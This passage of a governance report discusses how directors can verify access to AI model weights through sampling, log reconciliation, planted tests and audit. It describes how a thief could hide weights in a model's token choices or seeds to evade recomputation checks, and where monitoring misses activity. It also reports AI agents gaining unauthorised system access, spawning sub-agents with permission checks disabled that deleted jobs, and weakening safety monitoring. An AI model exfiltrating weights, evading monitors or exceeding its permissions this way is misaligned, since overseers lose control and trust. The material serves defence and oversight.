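A language model might shorten the summary of the late read to "one duplicate read on run 07, probably a network retry". That is a bad guess, because a network retry happens within seconds and this read came 41 minutes late. But the summary would contain no false facts, and duplicate reads happen on most restarts, so a director who wasn't told about the delay would have no reason to question it.

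Canale required models to list the events behind each verdict, and software checked that those events existed. No model cited an event that wasn't in the evidence, but the check can't detect an important event that a model left out. In Canale's tests, models also dismissed real attacks because of plausible cover stories in parts of the log that an attacker could write to.

The company can reduce the risk by having ordinary software fill in the facts in each summary, leaving the model to write only the explanation. The software would list the time since the last restart, the number of reads, the machines involved and any matching repair record. A reader would then see "41 minutes" next to "network retry" and could notice that the explanation doesn't fit the timing. Each summary should also link to the original log lines, which AU-7 already requires the company to leave unaltered.

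None of this helps when a model closes a case without writing a summary. Directors would need a count of those cases, and somebody would have to reopen a random sample to estimate how many the model got wrong.

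## The case for investigating a sample in depth

When auditors have too many records to read, they pick a few and trace each one through other people's records until they know what happened. Reopening a random sample of closed cases does the same on a small scale. On this view, a company learns more about its controls by fully investigating 300 reads than by having software skim 7.6 million. The software checks the same fields in every line, so a forged record that passes once will pass every time. An investigator can also check evidence outside the log, such as whether a GPU reported as broken really is.

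### One read, from log line to network switch

Say the draw picks the read in the sample log line, when run07-trainer loaded shard 9311 at 03:12 on 14 November. The investigator would work outward from it:

1. The scheduler's record shows that restart 288 began at 03:11 because a GPU had failed. The investigator finds the repair ticket and talks to the technician who replaced the part.
2. The machine kept a digital fingerprint of the program it ran. The investigator rebuilds the program from the approved source code and checks that the fingerprints match.
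3. The purpose register names the approver. The investigator asks what the approver looked at before signing, since a genuine approval can still be a careless one.
4. GPU 7 should have resumed training and later written its part of checkpoint 413. The investigator looks for that write, and for any other file on the machine big enough to hold 1.9 gigabytes of weights.
5. Counters on the network switch show how much data entered and left node 1163. They show 1.9 gigabytes arriving at 03:12, and another 1.9 gigabytes at 03:53.

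The second arrival is the late duplicate read listed in the anomaly summary. The sampled read was legitimate, and a reviewer who saw only the 03:12 line would have passed it in ten seconds. Following it further led to the duplicate, which may not be legitimate.

If each trace takes four hours to investigate (a guess), 300 traces would take 1,200 hours, or about seven months of one person's work.

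### What 300 clean reads prove

If a fraction *p* of all reads are faulty, the chance that 300 randomly chosen reads are all clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is just under 1 percent:

(1 − 0.00994)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

0.00994 × 7,634,944 ≈ 76,000

After 300 clean traces, the company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of its reads are faulty. That still leaves room for about 76,000 faulty reads. (A shortcut gives nearly the same answer: divide 3 by the number of clean traces.)

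The sample is much less likely to include any of the five illegitimate reads in the running example. The chance is about 5 × 300 ÷ 7,634,944, or 1 in 5,000. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the company would have to trace about 45 percent of the log, which is the fraction *f* for which (1 − *f*)⁵ = 0.05.

| Reads traced, all clean | Faulty reads that could remain (95% confidence) | Chance of including any of the five | Work at four hours each |
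|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 76,000 | 0.02% | 7 months |
| 3,000 | 7,600 | 0.2% | 6 years |
| 30,000 | 760 | 2% | 60 years |
| 300,000 | 75 | 18% | 600 years |
| 3.44 million | 4 | 95% | 6,900 years |

A sample is much better at catching common faults. If one read in 50 went to a machine with out-of-date software, a sample of 300 would contain about six such reads on average, and only about one sample in 400 would contain none. Faults in routine compliance tend to be common because a single cause, such as an expired approval or a badly configured machine, affects thousands of reads. A thief, however, has good reason to keep the number of illicit reads small. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that staff and software follow the rules, but it gives almost no assurance against theft.

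### Looking at the whole restart

Investigating the whole restart around each sampled read helps far more than adding reads to the sample. Three hundred reads drawn at random would fall in about 221 of the 466 restarts. Suppose software also compares all the reads in each of those restarts with the scheduler's list of GPUs, and a person accounts for any extra reads. If the five illegitimate reads happened in five different restarts, the chance that at least one comes under review rises from 1 in 5,000 to 96 percent.

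The extra work is manageable. In the invented baseline for the trainer, network retries add about six reads to a normal restart, so the 221 restarts would contain about 1,300 extra reads, nearly all within seconds of the original read. The company could also sample restarts directly instead of individual reads, and a sample of 210 restarts would give a 95 percent chance.

Research reads rarely come in such groups. When an engineer opens three old checkpoints, there are no similar reads to compare them to, so somebody has to trace each one.

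### Tracing risky reads more often

Auditors also divide records into strata, or groups, and sample some groups more heavily than others. A company might put a read in the risky group if it came long after a restart, went to a machine that had just joined the run, or relied on an exception. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Reads | Traced | Faults found | Estimated faults in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
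| Risky | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 7,632,944 | 100 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 225,000 |

If four of the five illegitimate reads were in the risky group, tracing a tenth of the group would have a 34 percent chance of including at least one of them. Tracing all 2,000 reads in the group would include all four, but would take one person four years.

Directors need to see the results for each group separately. All ten faults were in the risky group, where each trace represents only ten reads, so they suggest about 100 faulty reads. Pooling all 300 traces would give a fault rate of 3.3 percent, or about 254,000 faulty reads.

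An intruder who knows what makes a read risky will try to look ordinary. If all five illegitimate reads looked ordinary, the 100 traces left for the ordinary group would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of including one of them. A company that moves its whole sample to the risky group would have no chance of finding such a read, or of learning that its idea of "risky" is wrong.

### Audits as a game against an insider

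Even a small sample may deter thieves if they can't predict what it will include. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, compare this to the panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could see into any cell but the prisoners couldn't see the guard. They add that the thief must also be unable to take everything in one go.

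Someone outside the team under audit should therefore draw the sample after the accesses have happened. On the second condition, a thief who copies a finished model one shard at a time needs 203 reads. If investigators trace one read in 100 at random, they have an 87 percent chance of tracing at least one of the 203. If the thief copies everything in a single restart and the company investigates one restart in 100, the chance of investigating that restart is 1 percent, so the company has to rely on the egress limit or an alarm about volume.

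*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses a game to model how an auditor should divide a limited number of checks. The players are a defender, such as a hospital, and an adversary, such as an employee who wants to look at records. The defender moves first, choosing how often to inspect each target and how severely to punish violations. The adversary learns both choices and picks the best response. Punishment also harms the defender, so the harshest penalty isn't necessarily the best.

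In a simple invented example, an insider can copy a finished model, worth 10 to them, or an old checkpoint, worth 2. The auditor can check only one of the two, and an insider who is caught gains nothing and loses 2. If the auditor checks a target with probability *q*, the insider's expected gain from copying a target worth *v* is *v*(1 − *q*) − 2*q*.

| How often the auditor checks the finished model | Gain from copying the finished model | Gain from copying the old checkpoint |
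|---|---|---|
| Always | −2 | 2 |
| Half the time | 4 | 0 |
| Three-quarters of the time | 1 | 1 |

If the auditor always guards the finished model, the insider takes the checkpoint. The auditor does best by checking the finished model three times as often as the checkpoint, which leaves the insider an expected gain of 1 from stealing either. To deter the insider, the company has to raise the penalty. If the penalty is 5 and the auditor checks the finished model about 68 percent of the time, the insider expects to lose by stealing either one.

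*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), a follow-up by the same researchers, models a more realistic audit department, with several auditors who can each check only some of the targets and a separate penalty for each target. This model would suit a company where one investigator understands training clusters and another understands the serving fleet.

The model fits employees better than foreign spies, because a company can dismiss an engineer but can do very little to an intelligence service. With no penalty in the invented game, the insider would gain about 1.7 under the best possible split. The game also assumes that an auditor who checks a violation recognises it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a paper in the same tradition, leaves noisy or partial verification to future work. A company can test whether its own investigators recognise violations by planting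 events for them to check.

### How the US government audits FBI searches

The FBI's searches of intercepted messages illustrate nearly every stage of this argument. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. This also brings in messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners, and FBI staff can search the collected messages for an American's name or phone number. Each search must have a foreign intelligence purpose, a suitably narrow search term, and specific facts suggesting it will find something.

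Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check samples of these searches. From about 2016 they found a growing number that broke the rules, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). FBI systems included the Section 702 data by default, so some staff searched it without realising. A batch tool also let one bad decision produce thousands of improper searches. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

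In 2021 the FBI changed the default and began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. A law passed in April 2024 required approval before almost any search about an American and required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days.

| Twelve months to November | Recorded FBI searches about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
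| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

A single investigation of foreign hackers accounts for most of the rise in 2021. The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports a count of 7,413 for 2025.

Compliance improved as the volume fell. The FBI's own auditors found that 96 percent of searches followed the rules after the first reforms, 14 points higher than in an audit before the reforms, HSToday reported in 2023. The Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate* puts the rate for 2023 at about 98 percent. In the year after the 2024 law, the division's lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that staff had labelled as being about Americans and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Many of the 127 were clerical errors, including 37 in which staff had mistyped the search term. In another 18, staff lacked enough facts to justify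 the search.

In effect, the lawyers traced everything in the risky group and sampled the rest. They drew 498 searches at random from those that staff had labelled as not about Americans, and four broke the rules. If these can be treated as a simple random sample, the true violation rate was probably between 0.2 and 2 percent, which is a useful measure of routine compliance. The lawyers also reviewed 10,667 searches from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, and found that 149 broke the rules.

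These two checks of the ordinary group found 66 searches that were about Americans. Staff had mislabelled them, and most had gone ahead without the required approval. The audit of "every" search about an American had covered only searches labelled that way, and the people being audited applied the labels. An AI company would have the same weakness if the program reading the weights could set the purpose recorded in the log.

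Auditing also seems to have had a drawback of the kind Blocki and colleagues include in their model. Several officials told the Inspector General that staff might be avoiding searches they ought to run because of the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline, which some employees called "FISA jail". Nobody who ran searches admitted that they were reluctant themselves, and nobody had analysed the reasons for the decline. The federal privacy oversight board raised a similar worry in its report on the programme, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a researcher who skips a safety test because reading the weights means an interview with an auditor.

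### Searches that never reached the count

In 2023 the court that supervises Section 702 called the FBI's progress encouraging. It also noted that the lawyers reviewing the FBI's searches could examine only a fraction of them and might have missed serious violations. A larger sample would not have found the problem discovered the following year.

The FBI's main search system had a filter that let staff pick a person from a list of people in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's messages. The National Security Division learned of the filter around August 2024 and later concluded that each use of it counted as a search. The system had never recorded those uses, so nobody could count them, check whether staff had good reasons, or include them in a sample. The division thought that most of the uses would probably have met the legal standard for a search, because the filter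 only narrowed an earlier search. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year, after changing the system to record each use.

The division's lawyers had no access to the system, but over the years they had spotted several functions that caused violations, sometimes by watching FBI staff at work. An auditor of weight access could similarly sit with an engineer for a day, and might notice a debugging tool that displays weights from a machine's memory and whose use the access log doesn't record.

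There may have been more. In March 2026 a judge on the court raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies, according to an anonymous source in Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute critical of the programme, cites reports that the FBI had been using a second tool without tracking the searches, and concludes that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. The details are hard to check, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, sued on 24 November 2026 to obtain the ruling.

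### Recomputing a model's answers

Random samples work much better against a theft that requires very many events. For example, a thief who controls a serving machine could get past an egress limit sized for customer traffic by hiding the weights in the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for this attack.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A thief can tamper with this choice to hide data in a sentence that looks ordinary to the customer. Where two tokens are both plausible, picking one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. But anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token the software should have picked.

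In Rinberg and colleagues' design, the company logs the prompt, answer and seed for every request. A separate verification server recomputes a random sample of these, and the security team investigates significant differences. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the server already has the answer and can test every token in one pass, while the model had to generate them one at a time.

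Machines that haven't been tampered with can also produce different tokens from the same input. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and a tiny change can tip the choice between two nearly tied tokens. The researchers therefore estimate how likely it is that rounding alone produced each token. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only tokens that the check would accept, and most positions have only one. In the researchers' simplified model, 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens, so the thief can hide at most one bit per 50 tokens, compared with about 16 bits per token if the check accepted any token.

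The researchers tested the check on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the information they could otherwise send. At that rate, a one-terabyte model that could otherwise be stolen in a day would take more than 200 days. The researchers present the scheme mainly as a way to move from the third of RAND's security levels to the fourth.

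The false alarm rate is less certain. The abstract gives a rate below 1 in 100 and the introduction gives 1 in 10,000, while the results show only a curve of the rate against the amount leaked. The difference matters because the rate is per token. At 1 in 100, about 99 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm, and at 1 in 10,000 about 5 percent would.

Sampling suits this problem because models are so large that stealing one through its answers takes a great many of them. If a thief hides a tenth of a bit in each token, a 500-token answer carries 50 bits, and the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3 405B would take about 130 billion answers. A company that recomputed one answer in a million would still check about 130,000 of them. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of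 including at least one that does, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a running score. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.) They first measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily. The score starts at 1, and each new answer changes it:

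new score = old score × (1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts. With *q* at 0.1 and *λ* at 2, a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.8. Honest traffic then does not raise the score on average, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If half the answers contained a mismatch, the score would typically pass 200 after about 13 answers.

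The real method combines seven such scores and raises an alarm at 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the prompts, model and serving software stay as they were during calibration.

In tests on four models, it caught every simulated attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried using Rinberg's rule as an alarm that went off at the first token rated dangerous. This alarm flagged nearly every honest stream of answers. It also missed every attack by a thief without the seed, because those thieves chose likely tokens, which are rated suspicious rather than dangerous under the rule. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed using the rule this way, but a company might well have tried it.

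A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can confine the hidden bits to near-ties, where honest machines also disagree. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new method did not detect this attack within 250 answers at any rate tested, up to 0.03 bits per token. At that highest rate, a service sending a million users 50 tokens a second each would leak about 1.5 megabits per second, enough to steal the weights of Llama 3 405B in 49 days. That assumes the thief collects every answer. With 1 percent of the accounts, the theft would take more than 13 years. Checking more than 250 answers might also catch the attack.

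All of this depends on conditions that the company has to arrange. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server is honest and can't itself leak the weights, that the log contains every answer exactly as it was sent, and that the thief can neither predict nor influence the draw. They also assume that the thief has no side channel, such as the timing of replies, and can't choose the seeds. A thief who could choose seeds could encode a message in them while every token passed the check, so they advise companies not to let users set seeds. To protect the log, they suggest storing cryptographic fingerprints on several independent systems, so that a thief who altered an entry would have to break into all of them to hide the change.

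## Whether the evidence shown to directors can be relied on

Recomputing a model's answers can reveal data hidden in them only if the log contains every answer exactly as the company sent it. The other approaches also depend on complete records. A report on exits can leave out a gateway, and neither software nor an investigator taking a sample can check a read that no system recorded. Even when the log is complete, directors receive a summary of it, often written by people who work for those whose conduct it describes.

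### Reads that never reach the log

A storage system logs the requests it answers, but there are other ways to get at the weights.

| Route | Why the storage log misses it | Where a trace might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Somebody restores a backup on a different system and reads the weights there | The backup system's own log |
| Memory | A debugging tool or crash report copies weights that a machine has already loaded | Files on the machine; counters on network switches |
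| Administrators' tools | An administrator copies a whole disk without going through the service that writes the log | The log of the system that manages the disks |
| Partners' machines | The partner's storage answers the request, and the partner keeps the record | The partner's log, if the contract gives access to it |

Evidence from a partner's systems may also go unreviewed for a long time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts of the evaluations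 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Gaps can also exist inside a company's own cluster. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary of the company's report, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged or monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

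Staff found out because the jobs disappeared. An unlogged read of a shard would remove nothing, so nobody would have a similar reason to investigate.

### Microsoft's missing fortnight

Logging can also fail on systems that a company normally records well. Microsoft runs programs called monitoring agents that collect log entries and send them to a central store. In September 2024, a bug stopped some of these agents from uploading properly, and Microsoft lost part of its customers' security logs. TechRadar's *Microsoft says it has lost 'weeks' worth of security logs* dates the malfunction to 2–19 September.

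Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September and began restarting the agents periodically, which made the logs more complete, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. Microsoft later fixed it by undoing a change to the service, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Mitiga, a security company, lists gaps in some services' logs that lasted until 3 October.

Microsoft told customers in a notice quoted by Business Insider that the services themselves had kept running. Customers therefore had little reason to suspect anything. A summary of unusual activity for those weeks could have been reassuringly short because the software had received less data to analyse.

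Comparing several security products might not have revealed the gaps. The incomplete records included sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, which also feed its security products Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that the gaps carried over into all three. They could therefore all have shown little activity only because the same logs were missing.

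A company can catch many accidental gaps in its logs with little effort by numbering the entries. If entry 5,101 from a storage server arrives straight after entry 5,096, four are missing. Each server can also send a test entry every minute, so that the company can tell an idle server from one whose logging has stopped. Meta's storage system for Llama 3 had 7,500 servers, so 7,499 test entries in a minute would mean that one server had stopped sending them.

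Someone who deliberately hides reads may be able to fake the numbers and the test entries. To catch that, the company needs records that the log's administrators don't control.

### Finding 405 reads that nobody logged

Accountants compare a company's books with its bank statements because different people keep the two records. This check, called reconciliation, also works for access logs. The scheduler records how many times a job started, the storage servers record how much data they send, and the service that holds the decryption keys records how many keys it releases.

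Suppose run 07 restarts nine times in a day. Each GPU reads 2 gigabytes on average, and the key service releases a key for every read. The totals below are invented.

| Record | Total for the day |
|---|---|
| Scheduler: reads expected from nine restarts | 147,456 |
| Access log: reads | 147,510 |
| Access log: data read | 295,020 GB |
| Storage servers: data sent | 295,830 GB |
| Key service: keys released | 147,915 |

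The log closely matches the scheduler's records. It contains 54 more reads than expected, or six per restart, which is what network retries would normally add. A reviewer who compared only these two records would find nothing wrong.

The storage servers sent 810 gigabytes more than the log shows, and the key service released 405 more keys than it shows. At 2 gigabytes each, 405 reads come to 810 gigabytes, the size of Llama 3 405B. Either the logging failed during some ordinary reads, or somebody copied the whole model and kept the reads out of the log.

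The missing 810 gigabytes are only 0.27 percent of the day's data. Storage counters rarely match a log perfectly, because they may count data that the network sent twice or assign a restart at midnight to a different day. If the company ignored differences of up to half a percent, a thief could take a full copy every day without exceeding the tolerance. The company should therefore set the tolerance in gigabytes, well below the size of a model, rather than as a percentage of traffic.

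The key count is more sensitive than the storage total. If the five bad reads in the running example had bypassed the log, nobody would have noticed the extra 10 gigabytes or so in the storage total, but somebody might have noticed five extra key releases. This check works only if machines have to request a key for each read. If a machine can keep a key and reuse it, one release may cover any number of reads.

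Reconciliation also fails if one administrator can change all the records. It covers only the systems that produce those records, so copying weights out of a GPU's memory would not change any of the totals in the table.

### A switch that turned off the filter and its log

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a gap that involved the use of models, not access to their weights. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers, the programs that filter out biological weapons content, did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

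The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Someone counting flagged conversations would have found none, whether or not the contractors had behaved properly.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. After discovering the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search them, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which contractors attacked the model, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

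The company could have discovered the problem much earlier through a simple comparison of the number of conversations with the number of classifier results. The platforms would have shown millions of conversations and no classifier results. But the comparison would have had to include the platforms, and Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered them as a source of risk.

Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of this kind that it did not know about. That conclusion is more useful to directors than the result of the search, because it concerns the systems that nobody has checked yet.

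The same report shows why a board needs to know how much of an activity the company monitors. According to the practitioner's summary, Anthropic's monitoring covers all extended reasoning from common agent software, 25 percent of impactful actions by common coding agents, and 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in that last category. If the monitoring samples this traffic at random, there is only an 18 percent chance that it examines any part of an incident spread over 100 exchanges.

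### Planting bad reads on purpose

A company can measure how well its checks work by staging improper accesses and counting how many it catches. These tests have to be harmless. Security staff might use run07-trainer's identity to read a shard of fake weights 41 minutes after a restart, from a machine that joined the run the day before. They would then see whether the read appeared in the log and raised an alarm, whether an analyst took it seriously, and whether it reached the report for directors.

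The arithmetic is the same as for a clean sample. A company that detects all 59 of 59 test events can say with 95 percent confidence that it detects at least 95 percent of events like these, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If it misses one or two, it needs more tests to make the same claim.

| Detection rate claimed | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
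| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Catching ten out of ten test events supports only a claim that the checks catch at least 74 percent of events. Even a system that catches 99 percent has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 tests without a miss. The company should decide on the number of tests in advance, because if it keeps testing until it gets 59 successes in a row, even mediocre checks will eventually pass.

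The result applies only to the kind of event the company planted. Catching all 59 staged copies of an entire model is no evidence that anyone would notice one late read of one shard. Testing four kinds of misuse this thoroughly would take 236 events, nearly one every working day for a year, and an intruder will look for a kind the company hasn't tested.

Outsiders such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, can help find weaknesses in monitoring. According to the practitioner's summary, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Such an exercise doesn't produce a detection rate, but each vulnerability suggests another kind of test event to plant.

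The analysts mustn't know which events are tests, or they will work harder on those. But they may start to assume that every strange read is a test. Someone outside the security team should keep a sealed list of the tests, written in advance, and confirm a test only after the analysts have finished investigating it. A thief who gets caught then can't pass off the theft as a test, because it won't be on the list.

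### Internal audit and its own homework

The head of security has an interest in the evidence looking good. If the same person sets the tolerance for mismatches, designs the tests and writes the board's summary, a poor result may be presented as acceptable without anyone lying. Software can also interfere with the evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

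In 2024, Schuett was among the first to argue that internal audit could give AI companies structured assurance about risks that tests of a model don't cover. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. A chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's risks, the board approves it, and the auditors report their findings directly to the board. The security team can dispute a finding but doesn't decide whether directors hear about it.

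Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, of the systems around them, and of the company's decision-making. System audits cover weight protection and logging, and they include testing whether the log captures the relevant activity in live operation. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and less disruptive, but can miss technical failures. Their example is Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, which had risk registers and incident procedures when intruders broke in through a known, unfixed flaw in 2017.

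They then compare three ways to staff the function.

| Arrangement | Risk to independence | Risk to information security |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium: outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework | Low: auditors work inside the company's existing security |
| Co-sourced: an internal head with outside specialists | Low: outsiders take part in important audits | Medium: the company has to control what the specialists see |
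| Outsourced | Low, but the provider may also want to sell the company other services | High: secrets leave the company, or the audit stays shallow |

They think co-sourcing offers the best balance. It suits weight access fairly well because internal auditors could examine raw logs that the company wouldn't send to an outside firm. But the outside auditors may then depend on what the internal auditors tell them. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence directly.

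In-house auditors who come from the security team have a related problem, since they may be checking controls they designed. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period before they audit their former work. Schuett also warned that genuine independence would be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

High-risk areas in other industries typically get an audit once a year, so the 54-day training run could start and finish between two audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding continuous auditing, in which software tests controls all the time. For weight access, this could mean that internal audit runs the daily reconciliation itself instead of reading the security team's version.

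### Outside auditors and the terms they work under

The White House accord calls for external auditors or evaluators as well as an internal team. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules, but the objection seems right. As Desai describes the accord, an auditor could issue a favourable report after assessing only how employees get permission to read weights, without examining any of the 7.6 million automated reads.

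METR's work for Anthropic shows how much the reliability of an outside review depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their review of the August report on the internal version alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. The reviewers say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they didn't change any conclusions during the company's review. That is reassuring about this case, but a company that disliked a review more might have used the veto.

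The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's conditions for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture is a large consulting firm, so a director might ask what else it sells to or buys from Anthropic.

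METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic shared non-public material for a review of its February 2026 report, and METR's reviewers wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that they did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

For the August report, Anthropic also let Claude Mythos 5 search internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Claude called the section largely faithful, but it found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. Claude could compare the draft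 with internal records, while METR's reviewers had only the report. But Claude was much less independent than METR, because Anthropic trained it and the review concerned the safety of Claude models.

### Letting auditors see the log without giving away the map

Checking the access log doesn't require seeing the weights, but the log is still sensitive because it shows which machines hold which checkpoints and when keys are available. Combined with the results of planted tests, it also shows which kinds of theft the company tends to miss. Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its August report. The report also lists ten controls that protect weights and redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six.

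Gomez and colleagues list three ways to limit what auditors learn: tiered access, clean rooms, and limits on time and volume. In the running example, tiered access might give all auditors the daily totals, give some of them log lines with codes in place of machine names, and let only the chief audit executive see the full records. This keeps most of the map from most of the auditors. However, an auditor who sees only codes can't inspect node 1163 in person and has to trust whoever holds the list of names.

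A clean room is a closed environment where auditors can examine the full records but can't take them away. They can take out only their findings, after the company has checked those for secrets. The room puts a lot of sensitive material in one place, and any analysis software the auditors bring in could contain malicious code. The company also chooses what goes into the room, so if its log omits 405 reads, the copy will too. Auditors should therefore be able to request the storage and key totals from the teams that keep them. The company could also use its check for secrets to soften criticism, so the published report should state how much the company removed, as METR's review of the August report did.

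Limits on time and volume reduce what someone can steal with an auditor's account. Access might expire after two weeks and cover at most 10,000 log lines a day. An auditor could then see about 2 percent of the log for the 54-day run, which is plenty to trace 300 reads but not enough to rerun the reconciliation. An auditor who found something odd on the last day would also have to ask the company for an extension.

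Every outside auditor is another organisation that attackers can target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. With employee-like access, it will presumably hold more worth stealing.

### Anthropic's trustees

The people responsible for oversight could also obtain evidence themselves. A director with a login to the reconciliation totals could compare them with the company's summary on any day they chose. The security risk would be small if the login showed only totals, but much larger if it gave access to the full log, since directors travel, use their own devices and are attractive targets.

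Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could play part of this role. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats was vacant in early October.

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it promised outside review of a risk report only if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomed the new risk reports but criticised how much these relied on self-reporting, since Anthropic set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact.

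An amendment in April addressed part of this criticism. It authorised the trust to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, and it formally required Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly. The briefings still come from the company, so they have the same weakness as any summary written by the people it describes. The power to request a review is more valuable because trustees can use it when a briefing does not convince them. They had not used it by mid-August, when the report on the eleven-month gap came out.

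## Which questions directors could answer

Anthropic's trustees can request an outside review of a risk report, but they don't have to. Company law gives most directors similar freedom. It requires them to have some way of learning about serious risks, but mostly lets them decide what to ask and what to do about the answers.

### The legal minimum

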